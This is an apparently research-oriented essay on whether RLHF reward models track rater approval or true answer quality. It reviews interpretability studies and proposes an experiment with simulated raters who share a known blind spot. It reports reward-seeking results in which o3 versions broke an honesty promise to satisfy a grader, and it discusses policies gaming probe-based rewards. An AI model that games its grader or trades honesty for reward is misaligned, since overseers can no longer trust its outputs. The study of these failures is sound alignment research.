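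Wang and colleagues come closer to testing qualities that can't be checked. They trained policies with their two reward models, and on creative-writing prompts the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69%, compared with 62% for the other. They attribute the gain to more careful checking of requirements such as word limits, which are the checkable part of creative writing. The reward models had learned from expert preferences, not verified labels, and the benchmark uses an AI judge. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the share of human reasons recovered was only 1.4 percentage points higher with the combined reward, compared with 12 points higher on the kind of data it had trained on.

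Training a reward model on truth can also have effects that developers don't intend. Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, and the models then tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Perhaps some of the political statements imply factual claims, or perhaps the pretrained base model associates a factual style with one side. Either way, the training transferred more than truthfulness, because it changed the scores of statements that express values, which can't be checked against an answer key.

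### Whether better labels answer the argument

Defenders of reward models can point out that developers don't have to use hurried generalists as raters, and that experts and correctness checks remove many of the mistakes the approval argument relies on. Critics can reply that this concedes the argument, because developers wouldn't need better labels if a reward model could correct the ones it was given.

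*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a view in which raters' judgments are evidence about something independent of them, such as whether an answer broke a rule. On that view, replacing an unreliable rater with a better one improves the evidence but doesn't change what it is evidence of. But this describes how developers use the labels, and training gives the network only the labels, not the developers' reason for collecting them.

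The critic is therefore mostly right about experts and AI judges. These judges reduce some blind spots but introduce others, and the critic's argument applies to their approval as it did to the crowd's. Verified labels are different, because a network that learns to predict a sound proof checker's results is predicting something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The critic can still say that the network learns whatever its labels reward, but most defenders would accept that claim, which is weaker than saying the network can learn only approval.

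The defender needs a reward model trained on tasks with a correctness check to track correctness on tasks without one. The labels can't guarantee this, since many functions fit them equally well and differ only on the unchecked tasks. The outcome depends on which concept the network learns, which was already in dispute when the labels came from ordinary raters.

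## What has been found inside reward models

Two reward models can give the same scores for different reasons, so some researchers have looked at the models' internal activations instead of their scores. Most of the tools for this come from work on ordinary language models. Many can show that a network contains some information without showing that the information affects the score.

### From the last activation to the score

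The scoring layer of a scalar reward model takes the activation at the end of an answer, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical 8-billion-parameter model), multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the last activation, b is a constant, and w is the list of weights, known as the reward direction.

Suppose h had only two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second measures how polished the writing is. A polished wrong answer is (−1, 3) and a plain correct one is (1, 1). If w is (0, 1), the wrong answer scores 3 and the correct one scores 1. Anyone examining the activations could always identify the correct answer, but that information doesn't affect the score. If w is (2, 1), the wrong answer scores 1 and the correct one scores 3.

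In real networks a concept is usually spread over many numbers, so researchers look for a direction in the activations rather than a single entry. A change in an answer affects the score only if it moves the last activation along w. Later layers may use or drop the information in earlier layers, so researchers have to alter that information to see whether it affects the score.

### Reading preferences with probes

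A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a range of open reward models for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The correctness labels were ratings from people, merged into "correct" and "incorrect". A probe trained on them can't distinguish a correct answer from one that a rater believed was correct. On this task the probe was 69.4% accurate for a Llama 3.1 8B baseline and 72.6% for the best reward model with the same base.

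Even these figures may overstate what the probes found. Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Mistral 7B and the other on Gemma 2B, both scored exactly 74.5% on correctness and 90.9% on complexity. Their probes would get identical scores if they always chose the more common label. If so, always answering "correct" would score 74.5%, slightly better than the 72.6%.

The same paper introduces inference-time probing, which is meant to show what a reward model relies on for a particular answer. The method groups the activations of labelled answers into clusters for each property, then measures how close a new answer's activation is to the centre of each cluster. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness clusters. The paper interprets closeness as reliance, but the distance calculation doesn't use the reward direction, so a reward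 model could place refusals in a tight cluster and still give them the same score as everything else.

The distances were useful in training. A policy trained while skipping answers far from every cluster won 62.5% of comparisons against its starting model, compared with about 57% for ordinary training. Skipping the same number of answers at random gave 54.3%. This suggests that scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers, whatever those scores depend on.

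### Splitting activations into features

Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that someone thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody specified in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as swearing or computer code. People or a language model name each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

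*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, with about 32,000 features each, on six of its layers. They estimated how much each feature affected the score, then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure their effects directly.

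Most of the features the researchers describe respond to surface cues. The reward model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know". It gave a higher score to "France's capital is Paris" when an exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem!" surrounded the sentence. Saying that the user was right and the assistant wrong also raised the score. Removing the features moved the scores in the expected direction but rarely removed the whole difference, so other parts of the network must respond to the same cues. The researchers also mention features that look closer to helpfulness, such as one for staying on topic, but give little detail.

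One reader counted phrases in the training data. When only one of the two answers contained a web address, raters rejected that answer in 940 comparisons and chose it in 199. When only one contained "I don't know", they rejected it in 230 and chose it in 165. The penalties match the raters' choices on average, and a reward model that predicts approval from easily detected evidence would learn them. Raters may have been rejecting invented links rather than links in general, in which case the model learned a crude version of their judgment. This reward model is small and old, and the researchers selected features using only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences, so the list may not be typical.

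Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all later layers, and computed the score as a weighted sum of the features:

score = sum of (feature's activity × feature's weight)

Every score can then be traced to particular features, which GPT-4o named. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. Features for offensive language and harmful advice have negative weights. The largest version did slightly better on RewardBench 2 than the conventional reward models it was compared with.

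These names mostly describe subject matter, though they sound closer to quality than "contains a web address" does. A feature for calculations could be just as active when the calculation is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare correct and incorrect solutions. The offensive-language feature also responded to a harmless joke about several nationalities in a bar.

Researchers tested one feature's effect on the score by rescaling the weight of a safety feature. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Since the score is a sum of weighted features, rescaling a weight was bound to change the score wherever that feature was active. The informative result is that the change was largely confined to the intended answers.

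*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found 32 safety-related features in reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, then used them to pick out the training comparisons with the strongest safety signal. Reversing the labels on a small share of these comparisons and retraining made the new reward models much worse at safety but barely affected their chat scores. The features therefore identify influential training data. But because the experiment changed the data and not the features, it doesn't show that the original models' scores depended on those features. A related method, *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), uses such features to correct for misleading cues in a reward model that scores reasoning.

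### Attribution and patching

Attribution splits a score exactly into one contribution per component, which is possible because the last activation is the sum of what each layer has added to it. Activation patching tests a component's causal effect on the score. A researcher runs the network on two answers, copies one component's internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how much the score changes.

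*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution and patching on two widely used 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The last few layers contributed most according to attribution, but patching them often made almost no difference. On one Skywork helpfulness pair, patching the first two layers had the largest effects. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

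Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can compensate when a late component changes, but nothing downstream can repair a change in the early layers. Another possible explanation is that swapping the earliest layers amounts to swapping much of the text. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact figures mean little. Still, calculating a feature's contribution to the score is evidently a poor substitute for measuring the effect of an intervention.

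Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts by comparing activations for contrasting answers, then added each direction to the network's activations. For Skywork, the results were:

| Concept | Alignment with the reward direction | Score change per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 |
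| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 |

An alignment of 1 would mean that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are unrelated. Agreeing with the user and being verbose raise the score slightly more than being helpful does. This may be less worrying than it looks, because the six directions probably share a general component that has little to do with their names. Confidence and hedging, for example, are near opposites, yet both raise the score.

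The score change is also between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for every concept. Simple arithmetic would produce this nearly constant ratio if the direction were added close to the scoring layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the network uses these concepts in real answers. When Nadaf tested answers directly, Skywork strongly penalised sycophancy, although agreement had the largest effect in the table. That test used only two pairs, so it is also inconclusive.

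### Editing the reward direction

The clearest evidence that a reward model can underweight useful information it contains comes from changing w alone. For *HARVE* (2026), Liu, Bo and colleagues assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length. In the legal and compliance pairs, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model introduced one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. One 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

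For each type of flaw, the researchers took training pairs on which the reward model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the change in the last activation from good to flawed. They then subtracted from w the part that lay along these directions:

new w = w − α × (part of w along the flaw directions)

The rest of the network stayed the same. Liu, Bo and colleagues report that, across eight reward models, the share of good answers preferred over flawed ones rose by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted types of flaw. For the reward model that had done badly on missing caveats, the share rose from 46% to 83% over all its targeted types. The edit added no information to the last activation, so that activation must already have contained information that separated the good answers from the flawed ones.

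With α = 1, the edited score would ignore the flaw directions. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the sign, so the edited reward models penalised what they had previously rewarded. It is hard to say what that was, because a flawed answer differs from the good one in both its persuasive presentation and the flaw itself, and the average direction combines the two. The edit could be making the score penalise a style, or making it use a representation of the error. The edit also lowered the same model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics pairs in RM-Bench from 36% to 29%.

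This experiment comes closer to testing the blind-spot claim than the feature studies do, since the unedited models scored the worse answers higher. But nobody asked ordinary raters to compare these pairs. If raters would also have preferred the answers without caveats, the original scores predicted approval accurately, and the edit made the reward models better than their raters. If raters would have noticed the flaws, the edit only corrected a poor prediction of their approval.

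### Explanations tested from outside

Other methods explain a reward model's preferences without examining its internals. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model preferred one answer. To test an explanation, a second language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

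The explanations passed both tests 38–48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Chance alone would give 25%, so the explanations contain real information, but most failed at least one test. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral, the recurring preferences included answering the request directly and breaking a procedure into steps, both of which often improve an answer. Others were friendly rapport, padding, polished language and a more decisive tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar mixture by rewriting answers. The present study tested the effect on the score, but its rewrites may have changed more than the named behaviour.

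*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) examines a reward model's score at each point in an answer. In one example, the answer names Rome as the capital of Italy. The score falls when the answer adds the wrong nickname, "also known as The City of Love". It also falls when the answer adds the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", but then partly recovers. The score is evidently sensitive to a factual error, though most raters would notice this error too.

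### Right answers inside models trained to give wrong ones

More direct evidence about truth comes from language models that aren't reward models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". For example, Bob accepts an addition result only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 datasets.

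They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then used them on Bob's. A probe that tracked the correct answer would stay correct on Bob's prompts, while one that tracked what the model was about to output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

The probes usually stayed correct in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). The best probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

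Bob resembles a rater with a blind spot, since his mistakes follow a simple rule. The experiment shows that a network can learn such mistakes and still represent the correct answers, but that its output may not improve as a result. Probes recovered the correct answer from the middle layers while the model gave Bob's answer. Some probes on later layers repeated Bob's mistakes.

That pattern could matter for reward models, whose score comes from the last layer. Nadaf found that the score difference between Skywork's preferred and rejected answers did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the network. A middle layer could therefore represent an answer as wrong, and later layers could still produce a high score.

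Unlike most reward models, the quirky models were also trained on correct labels clearly marked with Alice's name. These labels made up half of their training data, so training favored keeping the correct answers available. A reward model trained only on raters' choices has no separately marked set of correct labels. It may still have learned the correct answers in pretraining, but this experiment can't show that it retains them after preference training.

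### Finding truth without labels

Training a probe usually requires people to know which statements are true. In 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a method that mostly avoids this, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a direction in the activations that gives them opposite readings:

loss = [p(statement) + p(negation) − 1]² + [the smaller of the two]²

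The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so it still needs a few labels.

Critics questioned what the method finds. Fabien Roger showed in 2023 that some probes with random weights also scored well once labels were used to decide which end was "true". Scott Emmons argued that the method's success comes mostly from the pairs of statements, because taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most gives similar results.

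In the quirky models, the method closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hardest questions after training on Alice's easiest ones, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data, as its designers had intended, it closed 15%. One advantage was that probes that worked well for Alice rarely switched to Bob's answers.

In reward models, consistency also can't separate approval from quality when the raters' mistakes are consistent. A rater who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation, so "what the raters think" satisfies the loss as well as "what is true" does.

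### How much a readout adds

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations while it solves a mathematics problem can be used to predict whether its solution is correct. The researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over each solution, reduced each average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to labels from an answer key. The classifier identified correct solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer.

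Some of that accuracy could come from recognising easy problems, which would not help to rank two answers to the same problem. A second experiment addresses this by using a small linear scorer, trained on the activations, to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. The scorer's choices were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the Skywork reward model's choices and 47.2% for a single solution. The activations must therefore contain information about which solution is right, not just which problems are easy.

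But these are the activations of the model that wrote the solutions, and the scorer had correctness labels for the same kind of problem. A reward model reads answers it didn't write and usually learns from preferences. The comparison shows that Skywork's score didn't reflect all the useful information available, but not whether Skywork's own activations contained the rest.

More recent studies find that probes can add little to simpler evidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-only baseline. The paper points out that a model has to represent its own decision to refuse a question but needn't represent whether its answer matches the world. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised AUROC by 0.002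 to 0.060 over signals from the model's output.

There may also be no single direction for correctness. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, estimated each direction from 50 labelled examples. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions were almost at right angles, and a direction learned from science questions didn't work for misconceptions. A reward direction that followed correctness in one subject might therefore miss it in another. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its original claim that activations contain a large amount of unused information about correctness calls for caution.

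### The missing probes

None of the reward-model studies described here trained a probe on verified labels and tested it on answers that mislead raters. Wang, Huo and colleagues came closest to probing for correctness, but they used raters' opinions as the labels. None of the studies looked for a feature representing the rater, such as an estimate of what a hurried person would notice.

The absence of such features from the published lists is weak evidence that they don't exist. Researchers named features by reading the texts that activated them, which works well for features that respond to web addresses or insults. A feature for "most people would miss this mistake" might respond to a faulty proof, a dangerous drug combination and a program with a hidden bug. A researcher who also missed the mistakes would see three seemingly good answers with nothing in common.

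## Which internal findings would decide between approval and quality

Both sides of the dispute would expect a probe trained on verified labels to be able to separate correct answers from wrong ones using a reward model's activations. Raters often notice when an answer is wrong, so the model can't predict their choices well without some representation of which answers are wrong.

The quirky language models show that such a finding settles little. Even from the final layer, Mallen and colleagues could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well on Bob's hardest questions as on Alice's (an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867).

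The two hypotheses differ over how much correctness affects the score when raters couldn't have noticed the error.

### A test based on detectability

Let q be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let d be the chance that a rater would detect the error, and let s measure surface cues such as a confident tone. As a rough illustration, the two hypotheses are

approval: r = a·q·d + b·s

quality: r = a·q + b·s

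where a is now the weight on correctness and b the weight on surface cues. With a = 2 and d = 0.1, correcting an error raises the score by 0.2 if the reward model tracks approval and by 2 if it tracks quality. When raters catch 90% of errors, the figures are 1.8 and 2, which would be hard to tell apart in a real network.

The approval formula assumes that a rater who misses an error values the answer as if it were correct. A wrong answer is then worth a(1 − d) on average, and correcting it adds a·d. This is a simple case of Lang and colleagues' theorem that standard training recovers the value raters believe they are seeing. The formula leaves out the a(1 − d) term. That term cancels when researchers compare two versions of one answer, but it matters when they compare errors that raters notice at different rates. The formula is also only approximate, because if raters who miss the error pick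 at random, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 0.15, not 0.2.

Some errors make an answer more attractive to raters. In the earlier example where 65% of raters prefer the wrong answer, correcting the error should lower an approval tracker's score by 0.62. The formula can represent this with d = −0.31, although d is then no longer a probability.

A reward model could also do some of both:

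mixture: r = a·q·[m + (1 − m)·d] + b·s

The value of m runs from 0 for pure approval to 1 for pure quality. This model predicts a straight line when researchers plot the effect of correcting an error against d. The line passes through the origin for pure approval and is flat for pure quality. With m = 0.3, the effect is 0.6 at d = 0 and 2 at d = 1, and the ratio of the first to the second is m. An undertrained reward model has a smaller a, which lowers both effects but leaves their ratio unchanged.

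A serious confound is that errors people miss are often hard for networks too, so the effect could fade at low d because the network doesn't recognise the error. The test therefore needs errors that people miss and the network catches. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think researchers can find them. The team compared how hard contest mathematics problems were for students with how hard probes predicted they would be for a language model. The rank correlation between the two fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as the model's reasoning effort increased.

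### Raters with a known blind spot

None of the work described so far has measured this line for a reward model. An experiment to do so would resemble the one with the quirky models, except that all the training labels would come from raters who share a blind spot.

Researchers could start with engineering word problems that have an answer key and collect wrong solutions containing either arithmetic slips or unit-conversion mistakes. They would then program simulated raters to catch 90% of the arithmetic slips and 10% of the unit mistakes. In some runs, the raters would pick solutions with unit mistakes 65% of the time. Because the raters are programs, the researchers would know d for every answer.

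Before any preference training, researchers would check that the base model recognises both kinds of mistake about equally well and discard any mistakes it doesn't recognise. They would then train several reward models only on the raters' choices and reserve the true labels for testing.

The mistakes should be natural where possible. In the factuality part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, some wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models found the task hardest when all the wrong answers were natural, which suggests that inserted errors are easier to spot. A reward model might catch an inserted unit error, for example, because the sentence reads oddly.

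The behavioural half of the experiment measures how the reward model's scores change when solutions are edited. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. It uses 100 pairs per dataset in which a correct answer becomes wrong and 100 in which a wrong answer becomes correct, and reports the average change in score and how often the score moves in the expected direction. The new step would be to report both measures separately for errors that raters notice and errors they miss.

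Researchers also need to know how much the score depends on presentation. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, then computes

change = | lead over the rejected answer before the rewrite − lead after it |

This estimates how much surface cues, such as length, affect the reward model's score. If correcting a unit mistake also makes a solution longer, researchers can use the estimate to judge how much of the score change the extra length might explain.

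### How easy the blind spot is to learn

A flat line is evidence that the reward model tracks quality only if its training data could have taught it which mistakes raters miss. If the data contain no unit mistakes, the model can't learn from the labels that raters miss them, and a network trying to predict approval might also give correct conversions full weight. If the data contain thousands of unit mistakes and raters catch 10% of them, raters prefer the correct version about 54% of the time. A reward model that scores the correct version 2 points higher then has an average loss about 0.36 above the minimum on each of these comparisons, so training keeps reducing the score gap.

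The researchers should therefore vary the number of blind-spot comparisons from none to thousands. They should also vary the kind of blind spot, using a simple rule such as "all unit mistakes", an arbitrary collection of unrelated errors, and a misconception common on the internet.

Theory suggests these choices will matter a great deal. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that learn linearly from weak supervisors. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction the student can represent. Real reward models aren't linear learners, but the example is a good reason not to generalise from a single blind spot.

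A flat line would be much more informative if the researchers also fine-tuned another copy of the base model on the same choices, with a prompt to predict what these particular raters will pick. If this copy learns the blind spot and the reward model still scores by correctness, the reward model had enough data to predict approval but learned something else.

### Changing the activations

Editing answers shows whether a reward model's score changes with the edits, but not why. The model might give little weight to unit mistakes because it stopped representing them during training, or because it still represents them but later layers discount them.

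To distinguish these, researchers could use the true labels to find a direction in the activations that separates correct solutions from wrong ones, then shift the activations along it by the same amount for unit mistakes and arithmetic slips. If the reward model represents both kinds of mistake but tracks approval, later layers should pass on less of the change for unit mistakes than for arithmetic slips. Mallen and colleagues found that a direction computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements affects a model's output far more than one from logistic regression, so it is the better choice here.

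The push has to be applied early enough for later layers to combine correctness with anything the network represents about raters. At the last activation, adding a vector v changes the score by w·v whatever the answer is, so the push would have the same effect inside and outside the blind spot under every hypothesis.

Pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction can change its output and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recounts a counterexample in which the edited direction had two parts. One was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried information from the first part to the second, changing the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.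 Researchers can reduce this risk with controls, such as pushing equally hard in random directions or swapping in activations from real answers instead of artificial values.

The researchers would next search for features that represent the raters. They know which errors the simulated raters catch, so they can train a probe to predict whether the raters will catch a given error. Language models seem to represent something similar, which is how difficult a problem is for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted how difficult students found a problem with a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87, before the model had written anything, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports 0.88 for larger models. Some of this comes from recognising topics, since a method that only weighed the words in the problem reached 0.72–0.74. An answer to a hard problem can contain an obvious error,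 so difficulty is only a rough stand-in for how easily raters catch errors.

Researchers would learn more by changing a detectability feature than by finding one. Finding one wouldn't settle much, because a base model could contain one that doesn't affect the score. Suppose researchers alter the activations so that the reward model represents a unit mistake as one that 90% of raters would catch, instead of 10%. By the fuller formula, an approval tracker's score for the wrong solution should fall by 1.6, and its score for a correct solution should stay the same. Neither score should change for a quality tracker.

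### Changing the stated rater

A reward model that predicts approval might give different scores if it had different information about who the raters were. Adding a sentence to the prompt such as "an engineer who always checks units will grade this" is an imperfect test of this, because the sentence also suggests that units are important in the task, and a model that tracks quality could reasonably respond to that.

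*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in policies by testing whether a model's behaviour follows what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as fact, because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise the prompt as a test.

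Their early experiments failed because the documents described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was fine-tuned on documents that described EU law as favoring a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers solved this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on documents that gave two parties opposite preferences, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. On models trained to please a known party, the difference between the two copies correctly identified that party.

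They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, a model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and a leadership that valued honesty, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

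One copy of the reward model would learn that the raters ignore unit mistakes while the developers' written standard penalises them, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the scores follow the raters, that is strong evidence that the model tracks approval, but if they don't, that is much weaker evidence that it tracks quality. This is because a network could have absorbed "unit mistakes don't matter" as a plain fact about good answers, without representing any rater, and its scores would still overlook the same mistakes the raters do.

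### What each hypothesis predicts

The table uses a = 2 throughout and m = 0.3 for the mixture. The numbers only illustrate the pattern, since a real network's scores won't follow the formulas exactly.

| Test | Approval | Quality | Surface cues only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds correctness in the activations | Yes | Yes | Possibly, from the base model | Yes |
| Correct an error that 90% of raters catch | +1.8 | +2 | 0 | +1.86 |
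| Correct an error that 10% of raters catch | +0.2 | +2 | 0 | +0.74 |
| Correct an error that 65% of raters prefer | −0.62 | +2 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Make a missed error register as detectable | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Swap the described preferences of raters and developers | Scores follow the raters, if the network represents them | Scores don't follow the raters | No change | Scores partly follow the raters |
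| Change only the tone | Score may change | Score may change | Score changes | Score may change |

The fourth row is the most useful for telling approval and quality apart, because the predictions for the two have opposite signs. The second row is enough to identify a reward model driven only by surface cues.

### Objections to the design

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers the possibility that real raters' mistakes shift with their state during a session. A simulated rater, by contrast, misses the same 90% of unit mistakes all day. Shifting mistakes are probably harder for a network to learn, so it would be less likely to pick up real raters' errors than simulated ones. But real people also make mistakes that a base model has already learned from internet text, which may make those mistakes easier to pick up than an invented blind spot.

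The best reply is to make the simulation more realistic in stages. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators and found that the models could learn an annotator's behaviour from past labels, but less reliably from a short profile. Researchers could build simulated raters from such label histories, then have real people compare a few hundred of the pairs the simulated raters judged. If the real and simulated raters differ in which errors they tend to miss, the researchers can at least replace the assumed values of d with measured ones.

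A more worrying objection is that a "truth" feature may represent what people believe rather than what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote false statements that people of some period accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Comparing the two kinds can separate belief from truth, because a feature that represented only truth would give both the same low reading.

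Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that the objection has some merit. They fine-tuned a large Llama model to speak as historical figures and measured its activations with a truth probe, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Falsehoods that the figures would have believed averaged 0.43, and the fine-tuning accounted for only 0.05 of that. They acknowledge that such probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Before using a correctness direction in the blind-spot experiment, researchers could run the same check with popular errors, equally false claims that nobody believes, and truths that few people accept. If the direction also separates popular errors from unpopular ones, they can measure how much of it reflects popularity and remove that part.

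A probe is also limited by the judgment of whoever labels its training data. The experiment avoids this by using an answer key, which isn't possible where no key exists. One possible solution is to train a probe on easy, checkable cases and apply it to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this by training a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and using it to judge mathematics solutions. Mentioning in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions disrupted the methods more than adding punctuation or changing the tense did. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped only partly. A successful experiment on engineering problems would therefore show what preference training can do, but it wouldn't provide a reliable way to check a reward model's judgment of legal advice.

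There may be no single correctness feature to push. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder can split one concept across several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive feature doesn't mean that the information is missing. Redundant pathways can also hide the effect of a feature that the network uses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that domain-specific truth directions steer a language model's answers much better than a general direction does. Researchers can respond by finding a separate direction for each type of problem, or by swapping the whole activation at one layer between a correct and a wrong version of the same solution. Either method can mislead researchers who conclude too much from a failure. If a push has no effect anywhere, even on errors that every rater notices, they have probably pushed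 in the wrong place.

A network might also predict raters in a form that no search would detect. In the Alignment Research Center's prize competition, some entrants proposed identifying the human simulator by its resemblance to a known predictor of human behaviour. The organisers objected that a scrambled version could make the same predictions without any recognisable resemblance. Nobody has shown that training produces such networks. Measuring the effect of correcting errors at different values of d doesn't require recognising anything inside the network, so a scrambled predictor of approval would still produce a line through zero. This is the main reason to use the internal tests to supplement the behavioural one rather than replace it.

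Finally, the results might not hold for stronger models or during optimisation. Højmark and colleagues found that sensitivity to the grader grew over a single training run, so a measurement taken at one point can be wrong later. Repeating the experiment across several model sizes would show whether m rises or falls with capability. Researchers should also train a policy against each reward model and repeat the test on the policy's own answers, which may contain errors unlike any in the original data.

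Optimisation causes more trouble if developers build a reward from the internal feature itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes such a system, which uses a probe's estimate to reward a model for correcting its answers. The system limits the probe's reward to between 0.1 and 0.95, penalises badly formatted corrections, and uses separate judges to withhold or cap the reward for corrections without substance. A policy trained on this kind of reward could learn to produce answers that the probe rates as correct even when they are wrong. Researchers who want to use a correctness feature as evidence should keep it out of the training reward, or find a new one after training with fresh verified labels.

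### Results that would count, and results that wouldn't

The strongest evidence for approval would be a line that passes close to zero at d = 0 and falls below zero where raters prefer the error, measured on mistakes that the network can be shown to recognise. The evidence would be stronger still if changing the detectability feature lowered the scores of wrong answers and left those of correct answers unchanged. A surface cue could produce part of this pattern, but its effect should not depend on how many raters catch an error once the presentation is fixed.

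The most convincing evidence for quality would be a reward model that trains on thousands of comparisons in which most raters prefer an error, yet still gives a higher score when researchers correct it. The labels would have trained the model to do the opposite, and the second copy of the base model would have shown that it could learn the raters' mistake. To rule out that the reward model is predicting the judgments of people more careful than its raters, researchers could add errors that a proof checker finds and the network detects but careful people still miss.

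Several more familiar results wouldn't decide between approval and quality. A score that falls when a solution contains an obvious arithmetic slip fits either hypothesis. A feature labeled "factual accuracy" is weak evidence until someone has tested whether the label holds for wrong answers that look right. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that networks with random weights can receive interpretability scores similar to those of trained networks in some settings, so a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything learned. Their standard for strong evidence of a mechanism includes matched examples that differ only in meaning, controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

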